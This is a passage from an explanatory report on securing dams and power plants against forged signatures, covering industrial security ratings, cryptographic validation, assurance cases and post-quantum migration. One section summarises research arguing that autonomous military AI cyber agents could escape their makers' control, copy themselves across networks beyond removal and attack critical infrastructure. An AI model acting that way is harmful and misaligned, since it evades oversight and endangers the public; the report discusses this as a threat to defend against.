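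These numbers are invented, and a skilled attacker might also look for a way to disable the protection. But as long as the protection fails only 2 percent of the time, even an attacker who is certain to succeed at every other step succeeds only 1 time in 50. Better protection that failed 1 time in 1,000 would cut that attacker's chance to the same figure, with the VPN still broken and the controllers still unprotected.

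## What the evidence means for security assurance

The owner of a dam or power station can't test every device on site and so relies partly on other people's assurances. The most common are a security rating under an industrial standard, a government validation of the cryptography inside a product, and a written argument that the site as a whole is secure. All three usually assume that nobody can forge a signature.

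### Ratings for industrial equipment

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The series began with factory automation, but the IEC notes that the energy sector has adopted it too. An owner divides a plant into zones, chooses a target security level for each, and buys equipment that can meet it. iTeh Standards' *CLC/IEC TS 62443-6-2:2025* (2025) describes a method for manufacturers and outside evaluators to assess a component against the technical requirements.

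| Level | Attacker it is meant to withstand | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who misuses the system casually or by accident | Passwords or other logins; integrity checks on software |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods and few resources | Verify certificates, and check where messages and updates come from |
| 3 | A skilled attacker who knows control systems and has moderate resources | Also keep important private keys in protective hardware |
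| 4 | A skilled, highly motivated attacker with extensive resources | Also support approval by two people for actions with serious effects |

The hardware required at level 3 makes a private key harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an adversary from calculating that key from the public one. At every level, the rule for choosing algorithms is to follow accepted international practice. A controller rated at level 4 could therefore accept the same forged update as one rated at level 2. Approval by two people would not help if both use digital signatures.

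Some of the standard's other requirements don't depend on signatures. For example, components must support segmentation and backups, and a controller must put its outputs into a predetermined state if it can't operate normally. At Larkfield, the fictional dam, that state could be "hold position". But a controller that receives a well-formed forged command is still operating normally, so it would move the gate.

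### Validated cryptography

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and makes or checks signatures. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes how independent laboratories test modules against the FIPS 140 standard before NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results. More than 1,000 validated modules are active. American federal agencies must treat data protected by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

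Validation is good evidence that a module uses approved algorithms and implements them correctly, but it does not test whether those algorithms are secure. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes two ways a module may lose its validation if one of its algorithms fails. NIST can revoke the validation, typically because of a security flaw in the module, and agencies must then stop using the module. NIST can instead move the module to a "historical" list, for instance because an algorithm has lost its approval, and agencies may then decide whether to keep using it. Other modules that embed a historical one can become historical as well.

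A broken algorithm could therefore lead to the milder outcome, although it affects far more equipment than a flaw in one module. That outcome makes sense for a planned retirement. On 1 July 2022, for example, NIST made many modules historical because of key-agreement rules it had published in April 2018. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) tells suppliers of cloud services to federal agencies how to respond. A supplier whose replacement module was still in development had to check whether the old one had known exploits. If it had none, the supplier could record the problem as a dependency on the manufacturer and submit a plan. If it had any, the supplier had to record an open risk and consider a different module.

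That procedure works poorly when the break is secret. In December 2026, a supplier could honestly report no known exploit of a method that Anthropic and OpenAI already knew how to weaken.

The historical list also contains modules that are merely old. NIST scheduled every module validated under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to move there after 21 September 2026. Some changes of algorithm, however, don't move modules to the list, according to NIST's table of transition dates. Owners should therefore ask manufacturers which algorithms check logins and updates, rather than rely on a module's status. They may have to ask about the module too, because NIST warns that manufacturers who aren't on its list may have built a listed module into their products.

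### Written arguments

An assurance case covers a whole system, not just one product. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes how engineers break a broad claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, recording their assumptions as they go. They often draw the result as a diagram.

Larkfield's owner might claim that outsiders can't open the gates because the controller accepts only messages from the VPN, and the VPN admits only the control room and the maintenance contractor. The evidence might be a validated VPN product and a penetration test in which the testers failed to get in. The diagram might leave out the assumption that nobody can forge the VPN's certificates, because it seemed too obvious to write down.

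*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the term "defeater" for a doubt or objection that challenges part of such an argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that give a reason to believe the opposite of a claim from those that only give a reason to doubt it. A log showing that a stranger had opened one of Larkfield's gates would be the first kind. The gates may never have moved without permission, but a new way to forge signatures is still a defeater of the second kind, because the penetration testers could not forge signatures and their test is therefore no longer much evidence that the gates can't move without permission.

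*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends deliberately searching for defeaters and recording them, so that the people who write an argument don't notice only what supports it. They must then refute each defeater, reduce its effect or accept it as a remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to a claim that monitoring detects every new cyberattack within a day. According to the paper, Bloomfield and Rushby, who originated the method, set an accepted doubt aside and weigh the remaining evidence. That is reasonable if the doubt is minor. But if Larkfield's owner set aside the doubt about forgery, the argument would look as strong as it did before the break.

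### One break at a hundred sites

CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) points out that attackers tend to target particular control products rather than particular organisations, because a weakness in one product can be used against many victims. Products from competing manufacturers may also rely on the same cryptographic method. Breaking that method would cause a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that had seemed independent.

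Suppose 100 sites each use a VPN as a barrier, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing it for a local reason, such as a stolen password. The expected number of losses is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1 a year. If there is also a 1 percent chance each year that someone breaks the cryptographic method all the VPNs share, that adds 0.01 × 100, or 1 expected loss a year. This is ten times the expected losses from local causes, and all 100 sites would lose the barrier at once.

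If the owners share enough engineers to deal with two sites at a time, losses from local causes would exceed that capacity only about once every 6,600 years. The shared break would exceed it once every 100 years and leave 98 sites waiting for help.

These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the chance that a method will break. But even if that chance were 0.1 percent a year, the shared break would add as many expected losses as all the local causes combined.

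Giving half the sites a different method would not reduce the expected number of losses if both methods were equally likely to break. There would be about twice as many breaks, each affecting 50 sites. That is still an improvement, because the owners of unaffected sites could lend staff and equipment to the others.

Making an attacker break two methods on every link would help more. If the breaks were unrelated, the chance of both happening in the same year would be 1 in 10,000, so owners would usually have time to replace one broken method before the other failed. A post-quantum key exchange and a preinstalled AES key would be a good pair, unlike RSA and elliptic curves, both of which Shor's algorithm breaks.

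### Why safety ratings assume bad luck

Safety engineers have allowed for common-cause failures for decades, but mostly for failures that happen by chance. They rate protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, under the standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 2 means it fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and SIL 3 is ten times stricter.

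Suppose an emergency valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault lasts about half a year before a test finds it, so the valve is faulty about 1/200 of the time, which is within SIL 2.

Two valves in a row are safer than one because either can stop the flow. If each fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Engineers usually assume that a few percent of faults affect both valves, for example because the same technician misadjusted them. If 5 percent do, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 1,700.

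None of this arithmetic applies to an attacker, who can choose when to act, perhaps while one valve is out of service. The yearly test would not reveal that someone had broken the signature method, because the valve would still close on command. If both valves accept updates signed with that method, the attacker can disable both as easily as one.

The safety controllers that the Triton malware targeted in 2017 were certified for use in SIL 3 functions. The rating was correct, but it measured protection against faults, not intruders. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has also required a security risk assessment, although engineers have no failure rate to use for an attacker. The ordinary rating is more informative for a hardwired device, because if nobody can change the device remotely, a remote attacker mostly has to hope that it has already failed by chance.

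### Larkfield's argument without signatures

CISA's advice on zero trust, a way of designing networks that trusts no user or device automatically, starts by assuming that a breach has already happened. Larkfield's owner could do the same, and claim that no command can flood the town before someone stops it, rather than that outsiders can't open the gates.

| Safeguard | Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
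|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Each moving gate adds at most 10 m³/s every minute | Fixed gearing and a timed test | A new motor with adjustable speed |
| Independent protection | Only one gate can move at a time | Hardwired interlock, tested every year | A bypass that someone forgot to remove after maintenance |
| Detection | Staff learn of an unexpected release within 3 minutes | River gauge on a separate network | A power supply that the gauge shares with the controller |
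| Local authority | An attendant can cut power to the motors 15 minutes later | Timed drills, including at night | Illness or a blocked road |

With the river at its normal flow, the attendant would arrive 22 minutes before the town began to flood.

Working through the defeaters shows that the argument is weak when the river is already high. If rain has raised the river to 250 m³/s, flooding begins after 20 minutes, so the attendant has 2 minutes to spare. Above 270 m³/s, the attendant arrives too late. The owner should therefore limit the claim to flows below about 200 m³/s, which leaves 7 minutes to spare. When the river is higher, someone should stay at the dam with the switch on "local".

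The owner should also record that the argument doesn't cover people on the gravel bars, whose safety needs a separate case based on sirens and warning lights.

Breaking the VPN would change none of the figures. The VPN is still worth having because it keeps out almost everyone else, but the town's safety no longer depends on it.

In *Secure by Demand*, CISA recommends buying controllers that reject commands known to be dangerous and are designed on the assumption that an intruder is on the network. A controller at Larkfield could be set not to open a second gate while the river was rising quickly. This would stop many forged commands, but someone who could forge a firmware update could remove this check, so it should not replace the interlock. CISA also wants an expired certificate to raise an alarm without stopping critical processes. An owner can accept this more readily if a bad certificate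 can't lead to a flood.

### Engineering from the worst outcome

Larkfield's safeguards follow Cyber-Informed Engineering, Idaho National Laboratory's twelve principles for designing physical systems. The principles include physically limiting damage, simplifying designs and planning to keep working during an attack. The laboratory also promotes Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a more intensive procedure for functions that an organisation must not lose. Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman describe it in *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021).

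CCE has four phases. First, managers and engineers choose the few events that would do the most harm, scoring them on factors such as duration, danger to the public and how many places an attack could affect. Second, they gather drawings and details of the suppliers, software and maintenance routines relevant to each event. Third, they plan the attack as an adversary would, to find out what information and access the attack would require. Finally, they change the system so that the attack can't cause the harm, or at least so that staff would notice it in time.

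Like FERC's method for dams, CCE still works after a cryptographic break because it assumes that the attacker gets in. Its scoring also ranks a weakness higher when many sites share it. Losing one pumping station may not rank near the top of a utility's list, but losing forty that trust the same key probably would.

Both methods have moved beyond the laboratory. Florida Power & Light, one of the largest US electricity companies, took part in an early CCE pilot. In 2019, Congress ordered a related programme for national laboratories and energy industry volunteers to study protections, including analogue and manual controls. The US Department of Energy published a national strategy for Cyber-Informed Engineering in 2022.

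There is much less evidence about costs and results. There seems to be no published comparison of losses at plants that did and did not use CCE, so the case for it rests mainly on engineering reasoning and individual examples. The work takes a lot of time from experienced engineers, whom small utilities may not have. It also produces a detailed plan for attacking the plant, and the owner must then protect that plan. Applying the principles is cheapest before construction, because adding a circuit to a drawing costs far less than shutting down a working plant to install one.

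A rough calculation can show whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose a flood at Larkfield would cost $300 million, the chance that someone breaks the VPN's cryptography is 1 percent a year, and the chance that an attacker then uses the break to cause the flood is also 1 percent. The expected loss is $30,000 a year. An interlock and gauge that cost $150,000 and prevented nearly all of that loss would pay for themselves in about five years, or sooner if the owner also counted losses from stolen passwords and operators' mistakes. These figures are invented too. A dam with nobody living downstream would justify much less spending.

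### Could the harm be worldwide?

If one cryptographic break can expose many sites, an attacker might use AI agents to exploit them all at once. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that autonomous military agents could cause a catastrophe by attacking essential services. The paper places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale for catastrophes.

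The argument begins with the motives of governments. A government can coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. An agent that could retaliate even after its own government had been cut off might appeal to states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Governments in a hurry might deploy such agents before testing them properly. If one escaped control, it could copy itself across many networks or spread parts of itself over many machines, so nobody could be sure they had removed all of it.

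Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous agents could be robust enough to operate in computer networks, which are easier for software to understand than a battlefield because messages follow published formats. They point out that WannaCry and NotPetya, two much simpler programs that spread by themselves in 2017, caused more than $14 billion in damage. They also argue that defenders might not notice such large programs moving around, since thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected promptly. They doubt that a ban would work, because governments can hide these weapons easily and inspectors can't verify their absence.

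In 2025, researchers found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous attack agent. They considered the last stage of an attack, in which the agent decides how to achieve its goal and carries it out, the least developed. These findings are less reassuring after tests in 2026, in which Booz Allen's models reached all eight of their objectives on real control equipment, although a person had to approve physical actions.

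Agents could also remove the need for many skilled people, which limits large attacks in practice. AISI reported that a typical run against its protected office network cost $168, so attacking 1,000 sites at that price would cost about $168,000. Real plants differ from AISI's simulation and many attempts would fail, but a government could easily afford to try again. Forged logins would make more attempts succeed.

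*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible future weapon that could "suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure". It classes the weapon as "subnuclear" because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation might deter a government from using such a weapon but would not deter an agent that had escaped its makers' control.

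One reason to doubt that a worldwide catastrophe would follow is that entering a network is different from wrecking the equipment it controls. An attack on a signature method works wherever that method is used, but dams, turbines and substations differ, so an attacker has to meet the four conditions for physical harm again at each site to cause lasting damage. If independent protection fails 1 time in 50, an attacker who enters 1,000 plants and does everything else right damages about 20 of them. That would be a national emergency, but most of the plants would survive. This estimate assumes that protection fails independently from one plant to another. If all 1,000 plants used the same reprogrammable relay, the attacker might defeat the protection at all of them.

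Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), gives another reason for doubt. Attackers who work through someone else's systems find it hard to be fast, destructive and in control at once, because improving one usually worsens the others. AI has already made attackers faster, so this argument is weaker than it was in 2021. It still applies to an agent that has to learn how an unfamiliar plant behaves without setting off alarms or causing an early shutdown.

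People can also run much of this equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015 and some American water utilities did in 2026. But recovery sometimes depends on luck. NotPetya erased almost every copy of the system that managed logins at the shipping company Maersk. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there, and Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days.

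Manual operation would be harder in a large attack, because utilities usually borrow staff and parts from neighbouring utilities, which might need them too. Plants that now run unstaffed may have nobody left who knows the manual procedures. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual overrides, paper records and segmented networks, and note that many owners have put these off because of the cost or because they trust their outer defences too much.

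The number of deaths would depend largely on how long the services stay off. In February 2021 a winter storm cut electricity to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, some of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. The 2004 tsunami killed nearly a thousand times as many people. That toll is hard to reach with outages that crews can end within days, so severe but temporary damage in several countries is more likely than a worldwide catastrophe. The danger would be much greater if the attack destroyed equipment that is slow to replace. Large power transformers can take two years or more to arrive, and a region without enough of them could also lose its water supply, fuel and hospital care. Utilities can reduce that danger by keeping spare transformers and protecting the ones in service with relays that nobody can reprogram over a network.

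## Replacing the cryptography: measurements, deadlines and disputes

Independent protection limits the harm a forged command can do, but utilities still need working cryptography to keep most attackers out. Standards to replace RSA and elliptic curves have existed since August 2024. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, conclude that organisations can change their key exchange now with little difficulty, but that authentication and slow links remain difficult. Both problems affect control systems, which need authentication more than secrecy and often communicate over slow links.

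### Why control equipment changes slowly

Suppose a utility has 400 controllers that each last 20 years, so it replaces 20 a year. If every controller it buys from January 2027 can check post-quantum signatures, 80 of the 400 will be able to by the end of 2030 and 180 by the end of 2035. The last old controller will retire in 2046. To finish by the end of 2035, the utility would have to replace about 44 a year, more than twice its usual number.

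Updating the software would be quicker where the device allows it, but CISA expects some control equipment to be among the last systems to convert. Some plants, such as those that handle highly combustible materials, have to repeat extensive safety tests after an update. Others depend on programs that run only on Windows XP or another unsupported operating system. A nuclear plant may have to keep decades-old equipment because engineers have already shown that it meets the safety rules and would have to do the same for a replacement.

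A key fixed in hardware is harder still to change. When a modern controller starts, a permanent program checks the next program's signature using a public key, or the hash of one, that the manufacturer stored in the chip. An update can add a post-quantum check later in the start-up sequence, but it can't add a new signature method to the permanent program. Unless the manufacturer provided for a second method, the owner has to replace the chip or the whole controller. Where an update can change the method, the update still has to pass the old check, so owners should install it before anyone can forge the old signatures.

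Memory is less of an obstacle than some measurements suggest. Moon, Apurba and colleagues (2026), in *A Non-Invasive Cloud-Based Migration Strategy*, tested a chip representative of the better heating and air-conditioning controllers. It had 339 kilobytes of free memory, and they report that ML-KEM-768, the middle version of the post-quantum key exchange, needs 900. They conclude that no version of ML-KEM would fit. But they also cite an experiment in which a chip with only 264 kilobytes completed an exchange with the smallest version in 35.7 milliseconds. The keys for ML-KEM-768 take up less than 4 kilobytes, so most of the 900 is probably due to the software used rather than the method itself. Many older controllers, however, have far less memory than either chip, so owners should ask for a measurement on the actual device.

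### What the new methods cost

Computing speed is a smaller problem than message size. Gillot, Buchanan and Tehrani ran the new methods on seven models of the Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer (*Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures*, 2026). ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice-based signature method, used about as much time and energy as elliptic curves. Even the weakest of these computers had 512 megabytes of memory, so the result applies better to gateways than to small controllers.

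On ordinary networks the extra data hardly matters either. *PQC Migration* (2026) measured TLS connections and found that post-quantum key exchange did not slow them in a typical network, though the larger messages had more effect when packets were lost or delays were long. Many links in control networks are not typical. Some are still serial lines that carry 9,600 bits a second and use ten bits to send each byte, because they mark where it starts and stops. An ordinary Ethernet frame, the unit in which a local network sends data, holds up to 1,500 bytes.

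| Method | Signature or code | Time on the serial line | Ethernet frames needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES authentication code | 16 bytes | 0.02 seconds | 1 |
| Elliptic curve (P-256) | 64 bytes | 0.07 seconds | 1 |
| RSA-2048 | 256 bytes | 0.27 seconds | 1 |
| ML-DSA-44, the smallest version | 2,420 bytes | 2.5 seconds | 2 |
| ML-DSA-87, the largest version | 4,627 bytes | 4.8 seconds | 4 |
| SLH-DSA, hash-based, smallest version | 7,856 bytes | 8.2 seconds | 6 |

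An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, which takes about 2.5 seconds to send over a 9,600 bit-per-second serial link at 10 bits per byte. An operator could wait that long to move a reservoir valve, but if the controller signed every reading, a server that polls the site every five seconds would spend half its time receiving signatures.

The usual solution is to sign only when a connection starts and then protect each message with a short symmetric code. If both ends prove their identity with one ML-DSA-44 certificate each and agree on a key with the smallest ML-KEM, they still exchange about 13,900 bytes to start the connection, not counting names and headers. That takes 14 seconds on the serial line, compared with half a second for elliptic curves. A utility could accept this once a day. But after a power cut, when operators most need to see what is happening, reconnecting 50 sites that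 share one radio channel of the same speed would take 12 minutes instead of 27 seconds.

### Substation messages that cannot wait

Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* that the substation security standard uses symmetric codes for messages that must arrive within 3 milliseconds, because checking an RSA signature took longer. Streams of current and voltage measurements allow even less time per message. A common setting sends 4,000 messages a second, or one every 0.25 milliseconds, and the fastest sends one every 10.4 microseconds.

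Post-quantum signatures are too large to be practical here, even with a faster processor. For a single stream of 4,000 messages a second, ML-DSA-44 signatures would need 77 megabits a second, most of the capacity of a 100-megabit network. Symmetric codes of 16 bytes would need about half a megabit a second. Each signature would also be too long for one frame. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) explains that urgent messages, such as commands to trip a breaker, skip the internet's usual transport layers to save time. Those layers would normally split a long message and reassemble it.

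Hussain and colleagues tested Chaskey-12, a lightweight symmetric method, using code they optimised for speed. It caused about 90 percent less delay than HMAC, one of the two methods the standard recommends. To save time, their scheme authenticates only the parts of a message that change, and the receiver compares the rest with earlier messages. They tested it on a network of two devices, but a real substation may have dozens, and a relay may have to check several streams at once.

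Devices typically still use RSA or elliptic curves to get the shared key for these codes, so Hussain and colleagues use ML-KEM for that step. Any device with the group's key can forge another device's messages, so a second kind of check is useful. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) describes a test system that combines authentication codes with rules about how genuine messages behave. These rules might catch a crude forgery even if its code is valid.

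### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it fits best | Main drawback | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum gateway | In front of old controllers | Leaves messages behind it unprotected | Access to the network behind it, or a break in its cryptography |
| Hash-based firmware signature | New controllers | Needs a device that can check it | A break in the hash function, or theft of the signing key |
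| Hybrid of old and new methods | VPNs and logins | More software and keys to maintain | A break in both methods |
| Preinstalled symmetric key | Fixed links and urgent messages | Staff must install and replace keys | A copied key, or a break in the cipher |
| Quantum key distribution | Short links over the utility's own fibre | Special equipment and guarded relay sites | Control of a relay site, or forged authentication |

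A gateway is often the only practical remedy for a controller whose cryptography can't be replaced. Moon and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi 4 as a gateway. It completed a post-quantum connection in 2.48 milliseconds, only 0.38 more than with elliptic curves, and handled 443 connections a second. But it protected only the link from a user's phone to the gateway, and the onward links to the manufacturer's cloud and the air conditioner still used the old methods. A utility should therefore place gateways at both ends of the vulnerable link, with the second as close to the controller as possible. It also needs a spare, because a failed gateway cuts off every controller behind it.

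Hash-based signatures are the most attractive choice for firmware because they don't depend on lattices. NIST has approved two kinds. The first, which includes LMS and XMSS, produces fairly small signatures, but each signature uses up a one-time key, and signing two files with the same key could let an attacker forge a signature on another file. Manufacturers must therefore keep an exact record of used keys and make sure that restoring a backup never makes one available again. The second kind, SLH-DSA, doesn't need this record but produces larger signatures.

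Gillot and colleagues advise against SLH-DSA signing on small devices because of the time and energy it takes. This matters little for firmware, because the manufacturer signs it on its own computers and the controller only checks the signature. The signature's size also matters little, because it would add only 8 seconds to the roughly 17 minutes that a one-megabyte update already takes on the serial line.

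A hybrid method combines an old algorithm with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the US Office of Management and Budget, calls this an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". The difficulty is mostly in the software, since adding an elliptic-curve signature to an ML-DSA one increases its size by less than 3 percent. The receiver must check both signatures, because if it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to forge the weaker. A hybrid is a sensible precaution against a mistake in the new methods, but if someone has already broken elliptic curves, it is no stronger than its post-quantum half.

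OMB also tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys. That makes sense for an office with thousands of users, where distributing shared keys would be unmanageable, but it is poor advice for a fixed link between one control room and one dam, or for a substation's urgent messages, for which no current public-key signature is suitable.

A team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran three quantum key distribution systems on fibre belonging to EPB, an electricity company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and described the trial in *Trusted Node QKD at an Electrical Utility* (2021). In *Authentication of smart grid communications using quantum key distribution* (2022), Alshowkan and colleagues used quantum-distributed keys to authenticate messages between supervisory control equipment on a utility's fibre. These trials show that the method can work outside a laboratory, but not that it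 is worth its cost.

Żarski and colleagues report that several national security agencies consider quantum key distribution suitable only for niche uses. Its range is limited, so longer routes need relay sites that hold the keys, and it still needs another method to authenticate the two ends. An electricity company can use it more easily than most organisations, because the company may own both the fibre and guarded buildings along the route. But if a technician already visits a site every year, they could bring a year of keys on a memory card at much lower cost.

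### The deadlines and whom they bind

Governments set most of the dates below with quantum computers in mind, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their undisclosed findings.

| Source | Date | Requirement | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy for national security systems | 1 January 2027 | New purchases must support quantum-resistant methods | Mostly military and intelligence systems |
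| The same policy | 2030 | Phase out equipment that cannot support them | The same systems |
| US executive order | End of 2030 | Post-quantum key exchange | The most important systems of other federal agencies |
| The same order | End of 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | The same systems |
| OMB | 2035 | Convert the remaining systems | Federal agencies, except national security systems |
| Britain's NCSC | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Plan, convert the highest priorities, then finish | Guidance for large organisations, including infrastructure operators |
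| European Commission | 2026, 2030 and 2035 | Start, convert high-risk uses, then finish as far as possible | A recommendation to member states |

The NSA (2026) gives the first two dates. It requires the algorithms in the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). On 2 December, 30 days before the purchasing rule takes effect, the NSA published further actions for the owners and suppliers of these systems. They should list every use of public-key cryptography, including the checks on firmware, and give priority to signatures and hardware keys that they can't update later. They should also buy equipment with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, and plan to replace hardware where necessary.

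The White House's executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), applies its 2030 deadline only to key exchange in high-value and high-impact systems. OMB still allows until 2035 for the rest. Some reports suggest a broader order; Otto, for example, describes it as moving the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030. A federal dam's control system could be covered if its agency rates it as high-impact. For privately owned infrastructure, the order only directs agencies to "assist" owners with their plans, so Larkfield's owner has no deadline under it.

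The order could still help Larkfield indirectly. By 19 December 2026 officials must propose a rule requiring certain federal contractors to meet NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Manufacturers that sell to the government may then offer the same products to everyone. By March 2027 CISA must also describe what belongs in a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the cryptography inside a product. With such a list, an owner could see which method checks a controller's firmware without asking the manufacturer.

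Requiring new key exchange a year before new signatures suits agencies that worry about adversaries recording encrypted secrets and decrypting them later. Control equipment generally needs the opposite order, because a forged software update is more dangerous than a decrypted sensor reading. The RAND study *Evaluating Cryptographic Vulnerabilities Created by Quantum Computing in Industrial Control Systems* (Vermeer, Heitzenrater and colleagues) recommends giving priority to software signatures.

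Gillot and colleagues summarise the European dates. In *U.K. National Cyber Security Centre Publishes Guidance and Timeline for Post-Quantum Migration*, ABI Research doubts that industrial control systems can meet the British dates. The example of the 400 controllers supports that doubt about the 2035 date if the utility replaces devices only on its ordinary schedule, although gateways could protect many of the old devices in the meantime.

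### Hurry, or fix the passwords first?

In the first days of December, American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies urged faster adoption of post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. That article appeared two days before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their findings, though the companies did not say in their statement that anyone could break a standard method in practice.

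Other specialists would put simpler work first. Dragos advises industrial companies to "crawl-walk-run", starting with basics like changing default passwords on internet-connected devices. *This Is Not a Drill*, from the security and audit association ISACA, discusses CISA's 2026 alert telling some infrastructure owners to take all exposed control devices offline. Otto quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that better general resilience and a measured move to new cryptography remain important for most users and systems. But Horne wanted organisations with critical systems to speed up, so this advice doesn't give dam operators a reason to put off starting.

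Past attacks are a reason to put basic security first. In 11 of the 13 cases described earlier, the attackers either bypassed the cryptography or faced none. A utility would be spending badly if it put its whole security budget into ML-DSA and left a default password on its modem. CISA likewise recommends prioritising segmentation for old equipment and for systems that take a long time to update.

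Hurrying can also cause outages. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) distinguishes starting the change immediately from finishing it immediately. It notes that some of the NSA's steps must happen in order, since nobody can issue new certificates before setting up the authority that signs them. Buyers also have little choice, because only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed federal validation as of September. CISA mentions research suggesting that the new algorithms could make devices easier for attackers to overload, which is another reason to test them on spare equipment first.

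The argument for speed is strongest for purchases, because a controller bought in 2027 may still accept firmware signed with the same key in 2047, whereas a password can be changed in minutes at any time. For the utility with 400 controllers, each year of delay adds 20 that will rely on the old signatures for two decades. Asking for a hash-based signature in the next contract takes little staff time and may cost much less than replacing the controllers early.

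Larkfield's owner could do the work in roughly that order. In the first week, staff could change default passwords, unplug the maintenance contractor's line and leave the gates on local control when nobody expects to move them. Over the following months, they could add a preinstalled key to the VPN, then a post-quantum key exchange once the manufacturer has tested it. If the owner has to buy a new controller in the meantime, the purchase order should include the firmware requirement, even if the VPN work is unfinished.
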